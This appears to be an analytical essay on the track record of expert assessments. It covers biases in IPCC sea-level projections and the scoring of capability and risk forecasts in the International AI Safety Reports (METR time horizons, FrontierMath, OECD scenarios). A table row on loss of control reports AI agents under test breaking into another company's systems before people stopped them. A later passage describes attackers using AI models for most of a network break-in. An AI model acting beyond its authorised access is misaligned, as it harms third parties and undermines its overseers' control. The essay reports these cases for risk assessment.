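2. Estimate the ice loss by several simpler methods, print all the results and discuss how credible each one was.
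3. Present the projected range as a probable lower bound.
4. Count only what they could calculate reasonably well, and assume that the ice sheets would keep flowing at about the current rate.

The IPCC considered simpler methods and a lower bound for its 2007 report, but decided to count only what it could calculate. Its sea-level range therefore left out faster ice flow. For the more distant future of Antarctica, the report said there was "no consensus" and gave no number.

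Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, who worked on the report, later told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible with the information they had. Research using the simpler methods was only just appearing, and journals had not yet reviewed it. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, accept that new data were part of the reason, but also blame how the IPCC selected its authors and how they worked together. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reproduces long passages from their study in which scientists who worked on the 2007 report call the new data the main cause, and none mentions pressure to reach a consensus.

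According to the same passages, other teams working on the 2007 assessment did publish numbers when experts disagreed. The team on climate sensitivity showed the full spread of estimates with their probabilities. The working group on impacts gave a range for long-term sea-level rise from both ice sheets and stated its confidence in that range. All these teams worked for the IPCC in the same years, so its preference for consensus can't fully explain why one of them gave no figure.

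Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the decision within months. They argued that other evidence was available, including expert elicitation, in which researchers systematically ask specialists for their probabilities, and that leaving the ice out had made the uncertainty look smaller than it had in 2001. Solomon, Alley and colleagues called this criticism misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that "numbers are powerful" and that people kept quoting the 59 cm maximum without the warnings.

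Both sides have a point. The authors openly stated what they had left out, and there is no sign that they suppressed a better number. But they knew that their range omitted a process that was already raising the sea, and they could have presented it better, without new research, by calling it a probable lower bound.

Most of the people who studied this decision had an interest in it. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote the original criticism, the 2012 study and the paper by Brysse and colleagues, while the scientists who defended the decision had helped to make it. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence, offers a useful outside view. She found no misconduct, but she thought the 2001 report had been too confident and that the 2007 report should have explained why its assessment had changed. Like Oppenheimer, she wanted the IPCC to publish the full range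 of plausible outcomes.

### Leaving out what nobody can model

A forecast that leaves out a process is biased, and the direction depends on what the process does. If the process would have added to the harm, the forecast is too mild.

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, found that the first three IPCC assessments, like the 2007 report, left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables. Those assessments called a large contribution from Antarctica this century "unlikely" to "very unlikely". Kopp and colleagues argue that the problem was ambiguity, meaning that experts did not know the probability or could not agree on one. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned of a possible disaster in West Antarctica, while noting that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic,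 which is too little knowledge to support calling such an event very unlikely.

Omissions can also make a problem look worse or a solution look more expensive. Oppenheimer and colleagues note that most models of the cost of cutting emissions left out the technical progress that climate policies encourage. As a result, the models probably overestimated the cost, much as energy models overestimated the future price of solar panels.

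### The wish to speak with one voice

In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and others studied assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They summarise the book in the Scientific American article *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. Many of the scientists who worked on the assessments worried that officials would mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they looked for statements that everyone could accept.

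The article gives an example of how this can lower an estimate. In it, most experts think the answer to a question is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so that range becomes the consensus, which omits the possibility of 100.

Writing by consensus could also exclude low estimates. If most experts expected a value between 50 and 100 and a few thought it might be 1, seeking agreement would remove the 1. It tends to cut off whichever tail of the distribution is longer. For sea level rise, that is the upper tail, because an ice sheet can add metres, while no known process could lower the sea by nearly as much.

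The evidence that writing by consensus has changed a published figure is mixed. According to the article, participants in the 2007 debate strongly wanted to speak with one voice. Nearly everyone agreed that West Antarctica would probably disintegrate in the long run if the world kept warming, but they disagreed about the near-term risk, so the report described the long run. Yet the assessment authors interviewed for the 2012 study, which shares some of its researchers with the book, never mentioned pressure to agree. People can want agreement without feeling pressured into it, in which case interviews are a poor way to measure how much that wish affected them. The article also says that a demand for consensus doesn't always produce caution and that each case needs a close look.

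### Fear of crying wolf

Scientists who raise a false alarm can face public criticism. When the Arctic ozone hole that NASA had warned about in 1992 did not form, a *Washington Times* editorial accused some NASA staff of wanting to create a panic for ideological reasons. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another government agency, implied that NASA's work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said that the agency would issue no more press releases on the subject "until we have a complete story to tell".

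Ben Santer had a similar experience after the IPCC's 1995 report, when industry groups attacked him fiercely. He was the lead author of the chapter that attributed part of the warming to human activity. Neil Harris, the ozone chemist who thought the reports had underemphasised extreme outcomes, told Brysse and colleagues that the attacks had made later authors much more careful.

Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. If critics punish only overstatement, a cautious author will understate. Some scientists have criticised understatement, however. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, argued that his colleagues' reticence was hindering a warning about the ice sheets, and the scientists who wrote the 2007 report had to defend themselves in *Science* against criticism that they had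 said too little. But mild criticism from colleagues is easier to bear than a campaign by an industry, so the incentives probably still favour caution.

These episodes show that scientists had reason to be afraid and that NASA changed how it dealt with the press, but nobody has shown that fear lowered a particular number in an assessment.

### Literature deadlines

IPCC authors can cite only research that meets a cut-off date. Rahmstorf in 2007 and Pfeffer and colleagues in 2008 roughly estimated ice loss without a full model. Both studies came too late for the 2007 report, although its writing team saw some of the methods and results. Brysse and colleagues note that soon after the report, individual scientists estimated as much as 2 m of sea-level rise.

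A deadline makes a report reflect older evidence, so the report is too mild when the outlook is getting worse and too alarming when it is improving. The outdated emissions scenarios behind the 2021 report, for example, were too alarming.

The IPCC can also use a deadline to prompt new research. In 2015 governments asked it for a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, when most studies had looked at 2 °C. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) describes how the IPCC publicly encouraged researchers to study 1.5 °C and publish in time for the report. The new studies filled a gap, but other scientists had had little time to check some of the papers the report relied on.

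### Anchoring on earlier numbers

People who start from a familiar number tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that scientists had long kept the same range for climate sensitivity, even as their reasons for it changed, because a stable range was useful in dealing with policymakers.

This is plausible, but an unchanged range can also mean that the new evidence, on balance, gave no clear reason to move it. The revision test can detect anchoring only when the evidence has clearly shifted and the estimate lags behind it.

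The economist Ross Garnaut suggested a related cause, that scientists dislike straying far from the average view in their field. Brysse and colleagues reply that this would scatter estimates on both sides of the average and so couldn't explain a consistent bias in one direction. But the choice of starting point can produce such a bias. The 2007 assessment started from the current rate of ice flow, which will always be too low an estimate of future flow if the flow is speeding up.

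### Comments from governments

There is now good evidence that governments influence the text of the summaries, but much less evidence that they make it milder, as many people suspect.

*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examined government comments on the draft Summary for Policymakers of the IPCC's 2022 report on limiting climate change. Coders compared the text before and after the comments to see whether the IPCC authors had acted on each one. Of the 3,646 comments, the authors acted on 31%, and 8% led to a deletion. For example, they deleted the word "potential" from one paragraph at India's request.

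Crippa and Bayer then identified who wrote each passage and where they worked. A government's comment was more likely to be accepted if the team writing the passage included university academics from that country. When about a third of the team were such academics, the chance of acceptance was about 20 percentage points higher than when none were. The comparison accounts for the possibility that some countries write better comments and that some passages are easier to change. There was little sign of the effect for authors who worked in ministries or companies, so Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments were giving orders. They think academics accommodate their home governments because doing so may help them win appointments and research money.

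Their experiment didn't support this explanation. They showed 167 IPCC authors invented draft sentences with invented comments, and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent each comment. Academics were no more likely to accept a comment from their home government than from another. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and real authors decide in teams, which may make it less noticeable when they favor their home government. Another possible explanation is that authors find it easier to understand, or agree with, comments from people who follow the same national debates.

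The study didn't measure whether the accepted comments made the text more or less alarming. Governments want different things, and at the approval meeting in January 2007, a Dutch delegate tried to persuade the scientists to include a more dramatic figure for how high the sea might rise by 2100. The scientists declined. O'Reilly and colleagues observed the approval meetings for the latest reports and concluded that line-by-line editing sometimes makes the text less clear, which is a different problem from making it too mild.

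### How strong the evidence is

In the table below, "demonstrated" means someone has shown an effect on a report's contents. "Plausible" means the pressure exists or the pattern fits, but nobody has shown that it changed a published figure.

| Mechanism | Expected direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out what nobody can model | Opposite to the effect of the missing process | Demonstrated for ice flow in 2007 |
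| Wish to speak with one voice | Away from the longer tail | Plausible |
| Fear of crying wolf | Towards less alarm | Plausible |
| Literature deadlines | Towards older evidence | Demonstrated for ice studies in 2007 |
| Anchoring | Towards the earlier number | Plausible |
| Government comments | Towards countries with academics on the writing team | Demonstrated for one summary, though the cause and the effect on its tone are unknown |

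Of these mechanisms, only the fear of raising a false alarm always leads a report to understate the risk. The two demonstrated for the 2007 report lowered its sea-level range because they left out faster ice flow, which adds to the rise, and the newest research, which was more worrying than earlier work. In a field where new findings were more reassuring than old ones, the same two mechanisms would make a report too pessimistic.

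### Asking the experts separately

A good way to find out whether group writing changes an estimate is to ask experts individually and compare their answers with the group's report. In a structured survey, each expert privately gives a best estimate and a range, and the organisers combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance, so the experts don't have to agree.

Bamber and colleagues (2019) collected experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets will add to sea-level rise, and Horton and colleagues (2020) surveyed specialists on the total rise. For high emissions, both groups of experts gave upper estimates for 2100 that exceeded the IPCC's likely ranges at the time. This difference would be expected if writing by consensus lowers the top of a report's range.

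Comparing the surveys with the reports doesn't prove that writing by consensus biased the reports, because the two differed in other ways. An expert answering in 2019 had six more years of research to draw on than the IPCC had for its 2013 report. People who answer a survey may also be more worried than those who don't, and the IPCC's ranges covered only processes it thought it understood well enough.

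A higher estimate also isn't necessarily more accurate. We won't know for decades which estimates were closest, and some evidence makes fast ice loss look more likely while other evidence makes it look less likely. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) reports a Dartmouth College study that used detailed models and found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely. Experts who gave their estimates before 2024 couldn't have considered this study, and some might now give lower ones.

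The rule for combining experts' answers matters as much as the answers. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three experts estimate sea-level rise by 2100.

| | Likely range (cm) | Chance of more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30–70 | 2% |
| Expert B | 35–90 | 10% |
| Expert C | 40–200 | 45% |
| Average of the three | 35–120 | 19% |
| Overlap of the ranges | 40–70 | under 1%, if the reader assumes a bell curve |
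| Full span of the ranges | 30–200 | between 2% and 45% |

The overlap contains only values that all three experts consider likely, so it resembles a text that everyone can sign. But taking 40–70 cm as the group's likely range implies more confidence than any of the experts has, even if all three are honest. A reader who does so will think a rise of more than 1 m less probable than even Expert A does.

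Averaging keeps some of Expert C's concern, but readers who see only the 19% average can't tell that one expert said 2% and another 45%. The average also gives every expert equal weight, which is a mistake if C knows far more or far less than the others.

The full span shows the disagreement, and all three experts would accept that the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling inside it. But one expert can set the upper end, and if C is wrong, planners who rely on the span will build walls they don't need. A range this wide is also much less useful for making decisions.

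The IPCC used a version of the full span in 2021. Kopp and colleagues explain that it had four sets of sea-level projections, one of which used a structured expert survey for the ice sheets. The IPCC used that survey, and a model that allowed ice cliffs to collapse, only for the wider, low-confidence span and not for the likely range.

These authors disagreed as much as their predecessors had in 2007. Oppenheimer and the anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly followed them through the whole process and did 71 interviews with the chapter's 18 lead authors. Clase quotes O'Reilly in *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level Rise Projections* as saying that the authors held "strong, diverging views" but had a deadline to meet. They published the disputed outcome as a separate curve on the graph, which suggests that a group can write by consensus without leaving out what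 its members disagree about.

A cleaner comparison would use the report's own authors' estimates from before and after discussion. The experts who made the 2022 burning embers diagrams already gave their thresholds privately before meeting to agree on a figure. If the IPCC published such first answers beside the final ones for every major estimate, readers could see how far and in which direction discussion had moved each number, without waiting until 2100.

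## Scoring the capability forecasts in AI safety reports

A scorer can test the AI safety reports much sooner than the climate reports, because AI changes so quickly that a forecast published in February can be out of date by November. But the AI reports contain fewer forecasts to score. Most of their statements about capability describe what AI systems were already able to do, and most of the others describe what "could" happen next.

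The table lists the main statements that are precise enough to check, and a few vaguer ones that matter to planners. They come from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024, the first full edition of January 2025, and the February 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. "Extrapolated" means the report extended a published trend, and "quoted" means it repeated someone else's forecast. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train a model.

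| Edition | Statement | Origin | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A slowdown is by far the most likely course | Quoted from "some experts" | No date | No slowdown so far |
| May 2024 | Some models use 40 to 100 times the compute of 2023's largest | Extrapolated | End of 2026 | Unsettled |
| May 2024 | Training methods become 3 to 20 times more efficient | Extrapolated | End of 2026 | Unsettled |
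| May 2024 | AI uses at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity | Quoted | 2026 | The year is not over |
| January 2025 | Some models use about 100 times the compute of 2023's largest | Extrapolated | End of 2026 | Unsettled |
| January 2025 | Training some models costs over $1 billion in compute | Quoted | 2027 | Open; about $500 million by early 2026 |
| February 2026 | AI completes software tasks of several hours, at 80% success | Extrapolated | 2027 | Open |
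| February 2026 | AI completes software tasks of multiple days | Extrapolated | 2030 | Passed at 50% success |
| February 2026 | Even odds of 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath | Quoted | 2027 | Almost certainly passed |
| February 2026 | Even odds of 75% on the same problems | Quoted | 2030 | Almost certainly passed |
| February 2026 | 8% or 20% chance that six years of AI progress fit into two | Quoted | "Next few years" | Open |
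| February 2026 | Use of driverless vehicles is still limited | Quoted | 2030 | Open |

Every number in the table is a trend line or somebody else's forecast, not a probability the writers worked out themselves, so the table mostly tests which sources they chose and how they used them. The second Key Update didn't deal with capabilities, and the UN panel's July report is too recent to score.

None of these statements has clearly proved too bold, partly because it is still early to score them. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true before then, but it can't fail until 2030. Scoring the reports in 2026 will therefore identify forecasts that were too cautious before it identifies those that were too bold.

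### The compute forecasts

The compute forecasts are the most likely to turn out too high. The 2024 edition estimated that the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows 42-fold in 2.7 years and 97-fold in 3.3, so the forecast of 40 to 100 times continued that trend. Its skill score measured against the trend will therefore be zero whatever happens.

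The forecast is hard to check because developers often keep their figures secret. The largest 2023 model with a published figure used about 10²⁵ operations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs probably used more than 10²⁶ by late 2025, with growth of about fivefold a year. One more year at that pace would give roughly 50 times the 2023 figure, which is within the forecast range. But if an undisclosed 2023 model used several times more than 10²⁵, the increase may fall well short of 40 times.

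The 2026 edition's compute forecast is hard to score because it gives two different figures. The summary of key points has compute growing 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, while the main text has it growing about 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Fivefold yearly growth produces the first figure in three years and the second in five.

### Lists of what AI cannot do

Each edition also lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not yet do. These findings describe the present, so the scoring rules exclude them, but officials will naturally use them as a guide to the next year or two.

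Useful household robotics and reliably avoiding false statements are on all three lists. The 2024 list also included developing "entirely novel complex ideas". The 2025 list dropped this and added independent work on long projects, such as several days of programming. The 2026 list kept multi-day projects and added mathematics and science problems that need new insight.

The mathematics item may have been accurate when the experts wrote it, but it was soon out of date. According to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. An official who read the list in February as a guide to the whole year would have been wrong about mathematics within seven months.

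### Time horizons: the starting point

The best test of the 2026 edition is its forecast of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons by giving systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and recording or estimating how long each takes a person. It then calculates the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50% or 80%.

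Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes, which they elsewhere round to 30. They say that the length of tasks the best systems can complete has been doubling about every seven months.

The report gives no date or model for the two figures, but both match GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for that model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The forecast therefore starts in August 2025, six months before the report came out. A scorer who started it in February 2026 would project under 6 hours for November at 50% success, instead of the correct projection of about 10 hours, and would overstate the report's error.

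The projection is:

Projected horizon = starting horizon × 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of months elapsed divided by the doubling time. Fifteen months at seven months per doubling is 2.14 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 4.4. The 50% horizon should have reached about 10 hours by November 2026, and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 50 minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, so the projection was too low by a factor of 2.7. They also estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

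### How much of the error comes from the measurement

METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

Starting from 214 minutes, the seven-month trend gives about 16 hours for November 2026, which is too low by a factor of 1.7. The new starting point removes almost half of the error, measured in doublings. The November 2026 measurements added even longer and harder tasks, so their 27-hour result isn't strictly comparable with either starting figure.

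The rest of the error comes from the doubling time. The seven-month figure was an average going back to 2019, and there were already signs that growth had sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. METR's original tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to have begun with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

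The projections for November 2026 vary a lot with these choices:

| GPT-5's 50% horizon | Doubling time | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 17 min, original tasks | 7 months, long-run trend | 10 hours |
| 2 h 17 min, original tasks | 135 days, trend during 2025 | 24 hours |
| 2 h 17 min, original tasks | 109 days, trend since 2024 | 41 hours |
| 3 h 34 min, revised tasks | 7 months, long-run trend | 16 hours |
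| 3 h 34 min, revised tasks | 131 days, trend since 2023 | 40 hours |

Each of the recent trends came proportionally closer to 27 hours than the long-run trend from the same starting point. Two of them were too high, so the writers shouldn't have just picked the fastest trend available. Greenblatt thought in August 2025 that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. But the writers considered evidence published before December 2025, so they could have used his estimate and given both trends. A forecast of "between 10 and 24 hours by November 2026" would have been much better than a single trend, and still narrow enough to be useful.

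### How precise the horizons are

Estimates of individual models' horizons are very uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the report came out. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives the model's 50% horizon as 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were too few failures to show where its limit was. Even so, the seven-month trend gave only about 4 hours for that month, so the report's projection was below the whole interval from the start.

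ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large could reduce the 27 hours to 12, close to the 10 projected. But it would probably lower the starting figure as well, so the forecast would still be too low.

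Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

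This affects one of the year's main developments listed by Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 edition, which is that AI agents can reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That increase is almost entirely within the range where longer tasks are barely harder, so it is probably a smaller advance than it appears. Growth from 2 hours to 27 hours is more impressive.

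### Success rates and real work

The 27 hours can't be used to score the 80% forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the best 80% horizon had reached about 1 hour 10 minutes, a level the report's trend would have reached around June. The forecast of several hours by 2027 therefore looks reasonable and may prove too low.

The key points forecast that AI will complete tasks of "multiple days" by 2030 if progress continues at its current rate, but they give no success rate. At a 50% success rate, AI can already complete 27-hour tasks, which is more than three eight-hour working days, so the forecast has been met three years early. At 80%, AI is still far from meeting it. Because the result depends on the missing success rate, the forecast is of little use for workforce planning.

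The benchmark differs from a workplace in more than its success rate. Bengio and colleagues warn that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons he inferred from benchmark scores, at 80% success, with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

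Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from a different index of capability, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. But even a gap a tenth that size would matter. The same forecast could be too low for METR's tasks and too high for the ordinary assignments that an office manager might take "tasks of several hours" to mean.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy on the undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and the same chance of reaching 75% by 2030.

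The score of 97.6% is for Tier 4, the hardest problems, so it doesn't settle the forecast directly. But a model that solves nearly all of the research-level problems would almost certainly solve more than three-quarters of the undergraduate-level ones. It is reasonable to infer that both thresholds have been passed, the later one about four years early.

An even-odds forecast can't be badly wrong about a single event, so the timing is more informative. The experts' middle estimate for the 2030 score was 75%, and AI was almost certainly above that in 2026. The report quotes only this middle estimate, so readers can't tell how unlikely the experts thought such fast progress was. If it had also given the score that the experts thought had a 10% chance of being exceeded, readers could now test the experts' calibration as well as their best guess.

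The misses on mathematics and software tasks also count for less than two independent mistakes, because underestimating one training method could explain both. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, and both subjects have many such problems.

### The OECD's four scenarios

For the longer term, the 2026 edition relies on four OECD scenarios, each with a historical comparison. One comparison is to aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960, and another is to DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

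| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks of some hours with substantial human support, much as in 2025 | Already exceeded on software tasks |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant, improving more slowly than before | Software skills have improved faster than before |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Not reached |
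| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people at cognitive work, like a human remote worker | Not reached |

Events have most clearly contradicted the first scenario, in which AI reaches fundamental limits after 2025 and stays roughly where it was. Progress could still stall in 2027, but at a higher level than that scenario describes. The slower path also looks less likely for software than it did in February, though it could still prove accurate for skills such as learning new tasks on the job.

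A month of full-time work is about 170 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the 50% horizon would reach that length in autumn 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven. Part of the third scenario could therefore arrive two or three years early. The scenario also requires good memory, some learning on the job and some physical skill, and software benchmarks don't measure these.

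"By 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year, and the difference is large. At 80% success, the seven-month trend leads to tasks of about ten working days at the start of 2030 and six working weeks at the end. Both the "several days" in the report's text and the month-long tasks in the third scenario are fair descriptions of this trend in 2030, so forecasts of a quantity that doubles this fast need to specify the month.

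The evidence on the fourth scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development, is mixed. The report cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting said 20%, and generalist forecasters with strong records said 8%. That outcome requires three times the earlier pace for two years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused most of the increase. This makes a threefold pace look more likely than it did before, but the estimate covers only one company at one moment.

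AI is also still weak at some of the judgement that research needs. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bengio and colleagues had warned that gains in mathematics and programming might not carry over to other fields, and the evidence so far supports that warning well.

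As a forecast, the four scenarios together have almost no sharpness, and the report gives no probabilities for them. A reader could give each scenario a 25% chance without ignoring anything in the report. A minister would have learned more from even a rough statement that the experts thought a stall half as likely as continued progress.

The scenarios also combine abilities that may develop at very different speeds. Suppose that in 2030 AI completes three-month software projects but still can't learn reliably on the job and is very bad at housework. That would match parts of three scenarios without fully matching any of them, and people would argue about which one had come true. As with sea level, it would be better to make separate forecasts for software, for memory and learning, and for robots.

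### Was progress "largely" as expected?

Bengio and colleagues write that developments since January 2025 "have largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" outlined in the previous edition of their report.

The statement is true, but it would have been hard to get wrong. The January 2025 edition had allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, which covered nearly every possible outcome, and the writers picked the rapid version after seeing what happened. "Largely" suggests that something didn't match, but they don't say what. They cite large investments in data centres, better AI agents and the wide adoption of reasoning methods as evidence, but don't compare any earlier number with an outcome.

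The 2025 edition deserves credit for identifying reasoning methods, then only a few months old, as a possible source of further gains in science, software engineering and planning, though the verdict hardly mentions this. In July 2025 AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the methods have since spread throughout the industry. The edition said only that such advances "could" follow, so the statement can't be scored, but it did direct readers to the right area of research.

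The revision test offers another check, because successive editions estimate some of the same growth rates:

| Yearly growth | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 times | 5 times |
| Training data | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.5 to 3 times | 2 to 6 times |

Two of the three estimates went up and none went down. The earlier edition may have been slightly too cautious, but one round of revisions is very weak evidence of that, and the efficiency range may have moved because the writers used a different study. If the next edition raises the same two figures again, readers will have some reason to expect further increases.

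The cut-off date for evidence probably matters more to AI reports than to the IPCC's. A two-month gap between the cut-off and publication would be very short for a climate assessment. But if AI's time horizons double every seven months, as in the edition's trend, they grow by more than a fifth in two months, and if they double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost half. The starting figures were also four months old by the cut-off. The 2025 edition dealt with the same problem by referring readers to a separate update from its chair on advances made after the text was written, which is a sensible remedy as long as people read the update.

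### A longer record: Stanford's AI100 reports

The AI safety reports are too new to show how accurate such forecasts are over a decade. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, has a longer record. It has a panel of experts assess the field about every five years. Its first report, in 2016, covered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030.

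That panel was too bold in expecting driverless transport to become commonplace soon. Ten years later, driverless taxis serve some cities, but in most places people still drive themselves, and the experts quoted by Bengio and colleagues expect use to remain limited in 2030. The panel was more cautious about service robots, which it expected cost and mechanical reliability to confine to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up, and household robotics is still on the 2026 list of things AI can't do.

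The second AI100 report, in 2021, named independent mathematical discovery as an open challenge. By the 2026 edition, AI systems had found algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. The 2021 panel also judged that the field was still far from fully general AI. It gave no date for either, so neither statement can be scored as a forecast. A reader in 2021 would have had no reason to expect such rapid progress in mathematics.

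These examples suggest that expert panels may expect AI to handle physical tasks too early and abstract problems too late. There are too few examples to establish a pattern, and different sentences from the same reports might suggest another. A proper test would take every dated statement from both reports and have people who don't know the outcomes sort them by whether they concern physical or abstract tasks before anyone scores them.

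## Checking the risk judgements in AI safety reports

The AI reports give a few numbers for capability but state their judgements about risk almost entirely in words. Readers can still check whether later editions strengthened or weakened those words, and whether early forms of the harm have appeared. The table compares the wording on four risks in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), in the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and in the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues).

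| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | "Not yet any substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | "Difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term" | Fully autonomous attacks "have not been reported" | First apparent case, in July |
| Biological misuse | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | "Increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models" | Tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices | Apparently no attack publicly traced to AI help |
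| Loss of control | Risk from known systems "appears negligible" | Existing systems "not capable of undermining human control" | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving | Agents under test broke into another company's systems, and people stopped them |
| Jobs | Many people "could lose their current jobs" | The effect will "likely be profound" | AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | No effect on overall employment in the early evidence |

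### What "could" commits a report to

Writers who say something "could" happen commit themselves only to a probability above zero. If they call it "plausible", they also imply that they think it deserves attention, but not how much. "Cannot be ruled out" describes the current evidence, so someone could refute it today by producing evidence that excludes the event, but later events cannot refute it.

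Nobody can compute calibration from words like "could", because they don't state probabilities. Suppose a report warns that 20 things "could" happen within two years, and two of them do. If the writers meant a 10% chance for each, their estimates matched the outcomes. If they meant 50%, their estimates were far too high, and if they meant 1%, their estimates were probably too low. Anyone who picks one of these numbers to score the report is scoring only a guess about what the writers meant.

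### Cyberattack

In May 2024, AI systems could hack a very insecure website but could not carry out attacks that needed many steps. By January 2025, OpenAI's o1 model had found 79% of the vulnerabilities in one test, compared with 21% for a model released four months earlier. Bengio still reported that no published system had broken into a real network by itself, and thought the risk was "at least partially manageable" in principle.

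Bengio and colleagues went much further in the 2026 edition, where they found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations. One developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models for 80–90% of the work in a break-in, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. But Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI could not yet carry out a whole attack alone, because it lost track of long sequences and failed to recover from simple errors.

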